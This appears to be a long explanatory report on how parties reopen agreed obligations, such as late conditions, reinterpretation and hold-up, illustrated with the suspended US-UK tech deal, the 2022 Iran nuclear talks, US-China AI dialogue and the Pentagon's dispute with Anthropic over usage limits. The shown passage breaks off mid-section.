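# Reopening agreed obligations: how it happens and what prevents it in AI agreements

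## What it means to reopen an agreement

Reopening an agreement means trying to change an obligation after the parties have accepted it. Governments reopen treaties, companies reopen contracts, and AI developers reopen their public promises. Most of what scholars know about this comes from older industries such as mining, oil and electricity, where contracts run for decades while prices, governments and technologies change. AI agreements face the same problem, but conditions change faster.

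A recent example is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the United States and Britain signed on 18 September 2025 to cooperate on AI, nuclear energy, fusion and quantum computing. Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). Less than three months later, Washington suspended the deal. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote that Britain must first make "substantial progress" in trade talks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Reuters' *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025) added that Washington wanted concessions in areas of trade that the deal did not cover. They included changes to British rules on food and industrial goods. Kirkwood also lists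 online safety rules and digital taxes among the disputes.

Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement from May 2025, so Washington could cite a condition that Britain had signed. But nobody had defined "substantive progress", and the May terms affirmed that imported food must meet the importing country's own health standards, as TechInformed noted.

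Officials tentatively resumed work in February 2026, starting with nuclear projects, according to Reuters' *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that in August, after a threat of 100% tariffs, Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax. In late October Kirkwood still called the revival partial, and by then companies had dropped some of the investment pledges.

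### The life of an agreement

Most agreements begin as an agreement in principle, in which the parties accept the main terms and leave the details, the signature or the ratification for later. Signature fixes the text. A treaty usually then needs ratification, each state's formal consent to be bound, before it enters into force. The parties then do what they promised, a stage called performance, until the agreement expires.

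The early stages can take years, and at each step somebody new gets a chance to ask for more. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted its convention on AI in May 2024 after two years of drafting, with signatures to follow that September, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. When North Macedonia signed, its government still had to carry out a pre-ratification study and bring national law into line, as Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reported. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, but the final decision still lay with the EU's Council, according to sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*.

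Three forms of reopening go with these stages.

| Stage | What the parties have settled | Usual form of reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in principle | The main terms | Late condition |
| Signature, before entry into force | The full text | Late condition |
| Performance | A text in operation | Reinterpretation or renegotiation |
| Expiry | Nothing further is due | Renegotiation of a successor deal |

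A late condition is a new demand that a party makes after accepting a deal but before the deal takes effect. The party refuses to perform its side unless the demand is met. This works because the other side has not yet received anything.

A party reinterprets an agreement when it leaves the text unchanged but claims that the words require less, or permit more, than its partner understood. An understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on military AI leaves room for this. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in two ways in a single interview in November 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said in one description that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other that neither side may launch a "major military operation" without a human. A drone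 that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Either government could switch from one reading to the other without proposing any change.

Renegotiation is an open demand to change the agreed text. It is the easiest form of reopening to recognise, because the party has to admit that the existing text does not give it what it wants.

The British case is hard to classify. If the pressure over food rules was new, it was a late condition. If Washington's position is that "substantive progress" always included such rules, it was a reinterpretation. The difference matters to drafters because a closed list of conditions guards against late conditions, while a definition guards against reinterpretation.

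### Post-deal, intra-deal and extra-deal renegotiation

The standard classification of renegotiation comes from Jeswald Salacuse, a law professor at Tufts University. In *Renegotiating International Project Agreements* (2000), he illustrates it with one imaginary contract, under which a company builds a power station and sells the electricity to a state utility for twenty years.

Suppose the twenty years are over and the two sides discuss a second contract. Salacuse calls this post-deal renegotiation. The old obligations have run out, so the two sides aren't strictly reopening anything. But the first contract still affects the talks, because the company owns a plant built for one customer and the utility has come to rely on it. Similar talks take place in the AI industry at the end of each contract year. Palazzolo, in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, describes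 large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers, when software sellers traditionally push for a bigger commitment.

Intra-deal renegotiation happens while a contract is in force, under a clause that allows it. For example, the parties might agree in advance to revisit the price of electricity if fuel costs change dramatically. Such a clause does not guarantee a new agreement. Qatar and an oil company had agreed to negotiate over natural gas if the company found it in commercial quantities. The company found gas, the talks failed, and the company took Qatar to arbitration for refusing its proposals. The company lost because the tribunal held that a duty to negotiate in good faith does not include a duty to accept the other side's proposals.

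In an extra-deal renegotiation, the utility insists on paying less, with nothing in the contract to support the demand. Salacuse considers these the most difficult and emotional renegotiations because they are usually about who will bear a loss. In most countries the other party may lawfully refuse. Its decision depends on whether it expects to win more in court, after costs, than it would keep under a revised deal. It also depends on whether others would demand the same concession. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, banks were reluctant to ease Mexico's loan terms partly because Argentina would have demanded the same.

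Salacuse was writing about binding contracts, but many AI agreements are not binding. The American and British governments stated in their memorandum that it created no legal obligations. They could change it by mutual written decision, or leave it by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date. Washington instead suspended it, although the memorandum has no procedure for suspension. That looks like extra-deal renegotiation, but Washington could argue that the deal had never become operative, so there was nothing to suspend. There is no court to choose between these readings, so the outcome depends much more on each side's bargaining power than on which label applies.

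### Why parties reopen

According to the Program on Negotiation's *What Leads to Renegotiation?*, a party usually rejects a deal or demands new terms when keeping the contract would hurt it more than abandoning it. The harm can be political as well as financial. Salacuse gives the example of a resort near the pyramids of Giza. The Egyptian government approved it in 1974 for its economic benefits, then cancelled it once public and foreign opposition had made it too politically damaging.

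Several things can change the outcome of the comparison, including a new fact such as a collapse in prices or, in AI, a test result. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a planned model because it did not meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Any customer whose contract required delivery of that model on a fixed date would have had to talk to OpenAI again.

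A new government or owner may not want to keep an agreement its predecessor signed. Before he became Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham suggested that he would drop his predecessor's enthusiasm for technology companies and enforce regulation more firmly, though Kirkwood sees signs that he may make concessions to Washington. The bankrupt chatbot company Character.AI agreed in November 2026 to sell itself for $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sale depended on transferring users' chats without asking for their consent again, and that the promises about their privacy were to end when the sale closed.

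Rivals also matter, because a restraint is a greater disadvantage when a competitor is catching up. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in principle to set up an alert system for serious AI incidents. At the same meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His wish to preserve that lead is a motive for reopening the agreement.

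Sometimes only the parties' bargaining positions have changed. If one side has spent money or turned away other partners in reliance on the deal, its outside option (what it gets if the deal fails) has worsened, and the other side can extract better terms from it. Economists call this hold-up. The remaining cause is a gap in the text, which good faith cannot remove.

### Why no contract is complete

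Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not set out what the parties must do in every possible situation. In practice, every long-term contract is incomplete. Salacuse observes that a perfect one would need perfect foresight and unlimited drafting resources. Even then, a court might fail to apply it accurately. Parties from different legal and business cultures may also understand the same words differently when they sign.

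*Stable Agreements*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, illustrates the foresight problem with a real-life example. When war breaks out, the authorities may restrict lighting at night, leaving a business that has rented neon signs for years ahead with little use for them. The report argues that advanced AI makes this problem worse, because the larger the changes it brings, the harder it is to write agreements that survive them, and the more those agreements matter.

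The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) summarises the main idea of Oliver Hart, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics: if a contract cannot specify what to do in some future situation, it must specify who has the right to decide when the parties disagree. Whoever holds that right has more bargaining power and gets a better deal later, and so has more reason to invest in the relationship now, while the other party has less. In an ordinary bank loan, for example, the borrower runs the business as long as the payments arrive, and the lender may seize the collateral if the payments stop.

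The Technology Prosperity Deal was weak partly because its wording was vague, but also because the two governments named nobody to decide whether progress on trade had been substantive. Each could decide for itself, which gave an advantage to the one better able to wait.

### Telling justified revision from opportunism

If gaps in an agreement are unavoidable, some reopening is legitimate and may help both sides. In Tufts' alumni magazine, Salacuse advises people who face a demand for new terms to treat it as a chance to raise their own problems. It can be hard to tell a legitimate demand from an attempt to use leverage to extract better terms. Four questions help, though none is decisive alone.

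Is the fact behind the demand new? A party that knew it at signature has already had its chance to bargain over it.

One test of a revision is whether the event that prompted it was foreseeable. Everyone who signs an AI agreement expects models to improve, so almost every revision would fail a loose version of this test. It is fairer to ask whether the drafters could have named the particular event and written down what should follow from it. Courts apply a much stricter version of the test when a party asks to be excused because circumstances have changed.

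English judges once refused to enforce some revised contracts because one side had promised only what it already owed. Salacuse notes that in more recent decisions judges have looked for duress instead. It is still useful for a negotiator to ask whether the party seeking the change offers anything in return, because a party that offers nothing is usually asking for a transfer of value.

Salacuse notes that extra-deal demands often come with threats, such as slower performance or cancellation. A party that keeps meeting its obligations during the talks gives up that leverage, which is good evidence that it believes its case is strong enough without it.

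Washington does badly on these questions. Britain announced its digital services tax in 2020, and the first Trump administration threatened tariffs over it at the time. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, another American grievance, in 2023. Both were public knowledge when the two governments signed in 2025. In return for its concessions, Britain stood to get mostly the resumption of a deal it already had, along with relief from threatened tariffs, and Washington stopped performing while it waited. The best argument for Washington is that Britain had committed, in the May trade deal, to further talks on regulation and other barriers, as the German Marshall Fund's *The US-UK Economic Prosperity Deal* explains. Implementation of that deal had been slow, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). This justifies impatience with the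 talks, but a promise to talk does not oblige a party to give way, as the oil company in Qatar discovered.

The questions also rest on the assumption that the signed text is the deal, which not everyone shares. In a survey of more than 300 executives and lawyers from twelve countries, Salacuse found that 74% of Spanish respondents saw the goal of negotiation as a contract, while 67% of Indian respondents saw it as a relationship. Someone who holds the second view may regard a request for new terms after a shock as ordinary decency, and a refusal as the real breach. It helps parties to find out before they sign whether they differ on this.

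### Who can enforce an AI agreement

A party's protection against reopening depends on who could make the other side meet its obligations. AI agreements fall into four kinds on this basis.

Treaties and understandings between states have the weakest means of enforcement relative to what is at stake. The Council of Europe's convention binds the states that ratify it, but the Technology Prosperity Deal and the trade agreement underlying it are not binding, which is why neither Congress nor the British parliament had to approve the trade agreement. Whether or not the agreement is binding, an injured state must rely mainly on its own pressure, such as imposing tariffs or withdrawing cooperation.

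Courts can enforce government contracts with developers, but the government also has powers that no ordinary customer has. According to The News International's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls Pentagon deal ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ amid backlash*, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools shortly before its rival OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI went back to amend the contract within days.

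Contracts between companies are the best protected. Either party can go to court or arbitration, and the parties can put money at risk in advance. For example, the first buyer of Character.AI had to pay a $1 million deposit within two days of signing.

A developer's unilateral promise usually has no counterparty who could sue. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump signed it too, but only the companies took on obligations, which he called "morally binding". Hürriyet Daily News states that the accord is not legally enforceable, though its signatories left open writing the steps into law later.

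Character.AI's users were in a similar position until the company went bankrupt. Its sale then came before a judge, who could attach duties to the transfer of users' chats. A higher bidder won the auction in December 2026. Character.AI then announced that user data would go to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

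## How new conditions stall a deal that was already accepted

A party that wants more from a deal often does better to accept the deal and ask afterwards than to ask during the bargaining. After acceptance, the other side has already made its concessions and has usually stopped looking for alternatives.

Suppose an AI developer agrees with a ministry in March to build it a system, and they plan to sign the contract in June. The developer turns away another customer and hires engineers. In May the ministry asks for two years of free maintenance. Its officials call this a formality, or say that the finance department insists on it, and then they wait. The developer is already paying the engineers, so each week of delay costs it more than it costs the ministry.

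Every step here could be innocent, since ministries have finance departments and officials forget things. The demand becomes more suspicious when several signs appear together: the accepted terms left the item out, the demand arrived just after the other side committed itself, its subject has little to do with the deal, and the party making it calls it minor but won't drop it. Reopening points that both sides had settled is also a bad sign.

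### Small requests and impossible ones

In commerce, the mild form of this is the "nibble", which O'Reilly's *The Nibble Tactic* defines as asking for a little more after the two sides have agreed on everything, as car buyers and dealers do at the end of a long day. The nibbler wants the deal and will normally sign even if the answer is no. Some negotiators make a series of such demands, one at a time, which is known as the salami tactic. *Bargaining Tactics*, the Defense Acquisition University's guide for American defence buyers, warns that a side facing these demands can use up all its room to concede before it reaches the hard issues.

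The finance department in the example is what the guide calls a "bogey", a standard or a superior that the negotiator blames for the demand. The guide says many government negotiators do this themselves when they claim they have to use the rate the auditors recommended. Harvard's Program on Negotiation advises finding out whether the constraint is real and, if it is, talking to someone with more authority. In agreements between states, the constraint is often real because parliaments can refuse to ratify. It is useful to check whether the higher authority already held this view when its negotiators accepted the deal, because if so, they should have mentioned it then.

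A harsher kind of new condition is meant to kill the deal. A party may want the talks to fail without being the one to refuse, so it asks for something the other side cannot give, such as a decision that belongs to an independent body. From outside, this can look like hard bargaining. The best test is to offer another way of meeting the concern behind the demand. A party that wants the deal will usually at least discuss the substitute, while one that wants out will tend to find a new objection.

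### The arithmetic of hold-up

A party will concede up to the difference between what the deal is worth to it and what its best alternative is worth. Say the ministry's contract is worth 100 to the developer, and the other customer's contract would have been worth 80. In March the developer would give up at most 20 to keep the ministry, because beyond that it would do better with the other customer. By May that customer has gone elsewhere and the best remaining alternative is worth 50, so the developer will now give up as much as 50.

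The free maintenance would cost the developer 30. In March that request would have ended the talks. In May the developer does better by agreeing, since it keeps 70 and would otherwise get 50.

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described the problem in 1978 in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. They called the amount at risk an appropriable quasi-rent, the difference between what an asset earns with its present user and what it would earn with the next-best one. In their example, a publisher pays $5,500 a day to use a printing press. If the only other interested publisher would pay $3,500, the first can try to push the press owner's price down by almost $2,000 a day. They were most interested in common ownership as a remedy, in which the publisher buys the press. States can't merge, and few buyers of AI systems could buy the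 developer, so the parties to an AI agreement have to protect themselves by other means.

Oliver Hart and John Moore described a less obvious harm in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). In their model, a buyer and a seller know that their contract is incomplete and that they will renegotiate it. Each expects to share the return on its own investment with the other, so both generally invest too little. The harm therefore begins before anyone makes a demand, because a developer that expects the ministry to ask for more will hire fewer engineers from the start.

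The demander takes a risk too, because the other side may walk away. Let p be the chance that the other side accepts, d the value of the demand to the party making it, L that party's loss if the deal fails, and R the cost to its reputation, which it pays either way. Making the demand is worthwhile if

p·d > (1 − p)·L + R

which is the same as saying that p must exceed (L + R) / (d + L). With d = 30, L = 40 and R = 5, the break-even point is 45/70, or about 0.64. The ministry should ask only if it expects the developer to give way roughly two times in three. Changing one number at a time shows what encourages a late condition and what discourages it.

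| Situation | d | L | R | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 40 | 5 | 0.64 |
| The demander has a good alternative | 30 | 10 | 5 | 0.38 |
| The demander will drop the demand if refused | 30 | 0 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Other parties condemn the demand in public | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0.86 |
| The other side wants 20 in return | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0.90 |

Nibbling is common because a nibbler that will sign anyway risks only its reputation, so the request makes sense even at a one-in-five chance of success. L is negative for a party that would be glad to see the deal fail. That party can gain from a demand that has no chance of acceptance, as long as the failure is worth more to it than R. It will usually add a condition rather than refuse openly, because a condition does less damage to its reputation.

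Real negotiators don't know these numbers, and p falls as the demand grows. The formula is mainly useful for showing what a reply has to change.

### The Iran nuclear talks of 2022

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began to breach the limits a year later. From April 2021 the two governments negotiated indirectly, mostly through the European Union, over how both could return to the deal. In 2022 three demands held up an agreement.

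Both sides had accepted the 2015 text, so it was a baseline for judging what was new. But nobody signed the 2022 drafts. The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, notes that the parties published neither those drafts nor their official replies, so outsiders have to rely on what each government said about the others.

#### Russia's guarantees

Russia was one of the six powers that had made the deal with Iran. On 5 March, with a new text almost complete, its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, asked Washington for a written guarantee that the Western sanctions imposed over the invasion of Ukraine would not impede Russia's trade, investment or military-technical cooperation with Iran. According to Interfax's *Russia needs written guarantees from U.S* (2022), Lavrov argued that all would have been well but for an "avalanche of aggressive sanctions".

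The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called the demand irrelevant, and a French presidential official called it blackmail. Even Iran's foreign ministry said it was still waiting to hear the details through diplomatic channels. On 11 March Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief and coordinator of the talks, paused them because of "external factors", although a final text was "essentially ready", as The Iran Primer recounts. Britain, France and Germany said the next day that nobody should exploit the talks to get separate assurances, according to Iran Watch's *E3-JCPOA* (2022).

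Russia's chief negotiator said he knew of no impasse and that other parties also needed more time. He had a point, since Iranian officials were blaming Washington for the delay, and Takeyh, an Iran specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the reason for the stall was not entirely clear.

On 15 March Lavrov announced that Russia had received its written guarantees in the text of the agreement itself. They protected Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran, which was much less than he had asked for ten days earlier. Axios' *Lavrov says Russia received "written guarantees" over Iran deal* (2022) suggested that he might be backtracking.

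This was a late condition by any of the signs above. The sanctions were a new fact, but Russia had brought them on itself, and its general trade with Iran did not belong in a nuclear agreement. An assurance about nuclear work was more reasonable, because the United States had renewed a waiver in February that let Russia, China and European countries cooperate on civilian nuclear projects in Iran.

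#### The Revolutionary Guards

Washington and Tehran still had no deal after Russia's objection was removed, because they disagreed about the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2019 the Trump administration had put the whole organisation on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations, the first time another country's military had been listed. Iran wanted the Guards taken off the list.

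American officials said that the listing was unrelated to the nuclear deal, so Iran would have to offer something in return for its removal. Tasnim's *Iran After A 'Strong, Permanent' Deal in Vienna Talks, FM Says* reported Iran's position that Trump had listed the Guards as part of his "maximum pressure" campaign, so Washington had to reverse the step unconditionally. Iran's case has some merit, because the campaign was supposed to force Iran to renegotiate the nuclear deal, according to The Iran Primer. Removing the listing was part of restoring the deal if that meant undoing everything Washington had done to break it, but not if it meant lifting only the nuclear sanctions covered in 2015. The two governments were arguing about what they had agreed to restore, so "late condition" is too simple a label for the dispute.

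Iran still followed the familiar pattern in handling the demand. In March the foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, said that senior Guards officers had asked his diplomats not to let the issue block an agreement. Hardliners objected, and the next day he denied having softened Iran's position. In May he called the demand "minor", according to Iran International's *Iran Says Delisting IRGC Not Main Obstacle At Vienna Talks* (2022), but Iran did not withdraw it.

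The US government also faced domestic opposition. More than 80 House Republicans wrote to Blinken to oppose delisting, and a smaller group from both parties threatened to withhold support for the deal. Delisting would have had little practical effect, since the Guards would have remained under dozens of other sanctions. But compromise was no easier, because politicians on both sides cared about the symbolism.

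In March, the United States reportedly offered to delist the Guards if Iran publicly committed to de-escalation in the region, but Iran would offer only a private letter. The Media Line's *In Vienna Nuclear Talks, Iran Drops Demand To Remove IRGC* reported that an American official told CNN in August that Iran had dropped its demand for the delisting. Iranian state media had denied an earlier report that Iran had done so.

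#### The safeguards investigation

The final dispute was over traces of uranium that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had found at three undeclared sites in Iran. Iran was obliged to explain the traces under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was separate from the deal. During talks in Vienna in early August, Iran insisted that the agency close its investigation before the restored deal took effect.

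Borrell circulated what he called a final text on 8 August. According to *Iran Nuclear Deal Negotiations Reach Final Stage* (Davenport, 2022), it was the first draft to include a passage on the investigation. Under that passage, Iran would answer the agency's questions, and once the agency was satisfied, the other parties would encourage its board to close the file. Iran's reply of 15 August did not mention the passage. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, thought that Iran might have accepted it, and Borrell called the reply "reasonable". But on 22 August an adviser to the Iranian team said that no deal would take effect until the board had permanently closed the file.

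Iran sent a second reply on 1 September. It pressed for faster closure and added a demand that the agency not investigate Iran's nuclear past in future, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Nuclear Deal Talks Stall Again*. Borrell said the two sides were now diverging. On 10 September Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of having "reopened separate issues", in a statement the German Federal Foreign Office published as *JCPoA* (2022).

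Iran's foreign ministry called the statement regrettable because negotiators were still exchanging messages, according to the state news agency IRNA (2022). Tehran maintained the allegations were political and came from Israel, according to Iran International. Its officials also argued the nuclear agency was rehashing matters it had closed in 2015. President Ebrahim Raisi said Iran needed guarantees because the Americans had abandoned the deal once while Iran was complying with it. Russia's envoy sided with Iran and saw no serious obstacle in its reply.

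Western officials told reporters that Iran had dropped the safeguards demand on 15 August and then reinstated it, according to the commentary site EA WorldView. The claim that Iran dropped it rests on Iran's silence about one passage, which is weak evidence of consent. The demand to rule out future investigations is a clearer case of a late condition, because Iran added it after the final text. The other governments could not have granted this demand, because the agency is legally obliged to follow up evidence of undeclared nuclear material.

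Iran may have asked for this because it wanted the talks to fail, or because it thought the request was realistic. The agency had closed an earlier investigation in 2015, the year of the original deal, so Iranian officials had some reason to think that governments could arrange the same thing again. The public record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Delay hurt Washington more than Tehran. Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, but by 2022 it needed only weeks. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, grew from 43 kilograms in May to 55.6 in August. Washington's alternative to a deal got worse because Iran kept enriching uranium during the talks, not because Washington had tied up money in the relationship, as the owner of the printing press had.

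Iran could apparently withstand the deal's failure. Senator Robert Menendez told a hearing in May that China was reportedly importing 650,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day despite American sanctions. L was therefore low in the formula, and Iran risked little by making further demands. In November Joe Biden told a voter that the deal was dead, though his government would not announce it.

### The US–China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

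China and the United States have also been slow to turn agreement in principle on AI into anything practical. Their leaders met in California in 2023 and authorised talks on the dangers of AI, which began in Geneva in 2024. American officials arrived with high hopes. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reported that the Chinese delegation dismissed the risk of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips.

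China's change of subject in Geneva resembles Russia's in Vienna, except that the two governments in Geneva had agreed only to talk. China had not accepted any restraint on AI that it could then withhold in exchange for chips, so its complaint was an opening position. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The named sources for this account are American, and Chinese officials might describe the meeting differently.

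In November 2024 the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The export controls were still in force. If Beijing had intended to make chips a condition of any AI agreement, that was an obvious time to insist on it.

The talks then lapsed for more than a year, much more from neglect than from any attempt to extract better terms. Sullivan had urged the incoming Trump administration to continue them but found it uninterested. Interest returned in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*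 (2026) reported that in July officials were planning a first meeting for September but had not fixed the dates.

The two governments waited four months to meet, which is fairly normal when governments distrust each other, and neither publicly attached a new demand to the meeting. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Export controls had taken over the Geneva meeting, but the American trade representative said they were not on the agenda for AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Within a week the governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and another round of dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set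 up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit.

The public record therefore points to ordinary delay. Shortly before the summit, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued against making a deal at all, which anyone is free to do beforehand. He said that China had already rejected slowing down AI development and that nobody could verify its promises, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

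For most of this period, the two governments could hardly have added a late condition, because they had so little to withhold. The incident channel and the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in his November interview give them something to withhold. They also have plenty to ask for in return. A trade truce between them was due to expire that same month, and Washington had put off announcing new tariffs until after the September summit. If either government refused to open the channel until it got its way on tariffs or chips, it would be doing what Russia did in March 2022.

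### Replies at the table

A side facing a late condition should ask for the full list of demands before answering any of them, as the Defense Acquisition University recommends against the salami tactic of making demands one at a time. In the Iran talks, Iran's foreign minister spoke of three remaining issues on 15 August, but Tehran named four after the second reply, according to The Iran Primer. The two counts may divide up the same matters differently, but the other side could not be sure what it would get in return for a concession. Asking for the list works when the other side's negotiators know what their own government or board wants, though they may still think of new demands later.

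To keep new conditions from stalling an accepted deal, the parties need to list the open issues and agree that nothing else can hold it up, except perhaps a serious event that neither could have named in advance. In the 2022 talks to revive the Iran nuclear deal, Western governments used the original 2015 deal as this list and called everything outside it "extraneous". This worked fairly well against Russia, because its trade demand plainly fell outside the deal and Iran did not want Russia to block the revival. Iran itself disagreed about which demands fell outside the deal, so the approach worked badly against it.

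The EU also weakened its own position. American officials had been ready to accept the June draft, which did not mention the IAEA's investigation. By adding a passage about the investigation to the August text, Borrell accepted that the subject belonged there. He may have had no better choice, given how strongly Iran insisted, but the addition made it harder to tell Iran that the investigation was a separate matter.

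A party willing to discuss a new demand can ask for something in return. The Iran Primer's *Malley* records that Robert Malley, the American envoy, told senators in May 2022 that a concession outside the nuclear deal would require "something reciprocal" from Iran. In the earlier example, the developer could agree to free maintenance if the ministry paid more in advance. A counter-demand worth 20 would reduce the ministry's gain from 30 to 10, and the ministry would then need to be 90% sure of success before asking.

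Asking for a concession in return seems to have helped with the Revolutionary Guards demand, if Iran did drop it without getting anything in exchange, as reported. This approach suits demands that a party could reasonably grant in a trade. It would have been a poor answer on the nuclear investigation, because asking for any concession would have implied that governments could trade away the inspectors' independence. It can also add issues to the talks. Iranian officials complained in June that Washington was itself trying to settle bilateral issues through the nuclear talks.

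A party can put an expiry date on its concessions by saying in advance that its offer stands as a package and that it will withdraw what it has given if the other side reopens any part. This gives the demander a reason to avoid delay too, but only if it believes the warning. In January 2022 Blinken said that without a deal in the next few weeks, Iran's progress would make a return to the 2015 agreement impossible. The talks were still going four months later, when Menendez reminded the administration of that deadline. In September the European governments said they had reached the limit of their flexibility, while the State Department said it was not too late to conclude a deal. Iran could reasonably infer that the offer would survive another round. A party that isn't prepared to let an offer lapse does better not to set a deadline. If the parties can put money at stake, a deposit is more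 convincing than a warning.

All of these replies are easier for a party that can do without the deal. If the developer had kept the other customer interested until the ministry signed, its outside option might have been worth 75 in May. It would then have conceded at most 25, and the ministry's request for 30 would have failed. Keeping an alternative open takes time and money, and the partner may see it as a sign of weak commitment. It therefore makes most sense before signature, while the other side can still add conditions easily.

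Governments often have no second partner. Malley told the senators that the United States was fully prepared to live without a deal, and the United States kept imposing sanctions during the talks, but his claim became less convincing as Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew. A government waiting on an AI incident channel can prepare in a similar way by continuing to build its own monitoring and cyber defences during the talks, so that a delay does less harm if the other side adds a condition.

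## When a government buyer reopens terms: the Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike Washington in the Iran talks, the Pentagon had other partners to turn to when it asked Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude, the company's AI model. It could also punish a supplier in ways that no private customer can.

The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets a buyer use an AI system for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the seller. Anthropic refused the clause and OpenAI signed a version of it. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government treated Anthropic lawfully.

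### What the two sides had agreed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year award worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Neither side disputes these facts, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

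Accounts of what the deal allowed seem to conflict. Some reports treat the two limits as part of the 2025 deal, because a usage policy contained them. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had "never been included in our contracts". He meant that Anthropic had never sold Claude for those two uses, and he wanted to keep them as "exceptions".

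The court's findings support this reading. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But every version written for the Pentagon had prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

It is less clear who had promised what to whom. Judge Lin did not quote the text of the July award, and she describes the partners as the parties that agreed to the policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote of Anthropic's terms of service in its "existing contract with our Prime contractor". The Pentagon may therefore have accepted the limits mainly as a customer of Anthropic's partners. If so, it is harder to accuse the Pentagon of going back on terms it had signed itself. But it certainly knew about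 the limits. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### From a new platform to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dates the demand to September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. At this stage the demand was hardly a reopening, since a buyer is free to ask for different terms when it buys something new.

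On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts for buying AI services. After that, Michael had little room to compromise. The higher authority was real in this case, but it was Hegseth, who led the department that wanted the change.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on surveillance and one on weapons. Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and to help it move to another supplier if it preferred one.

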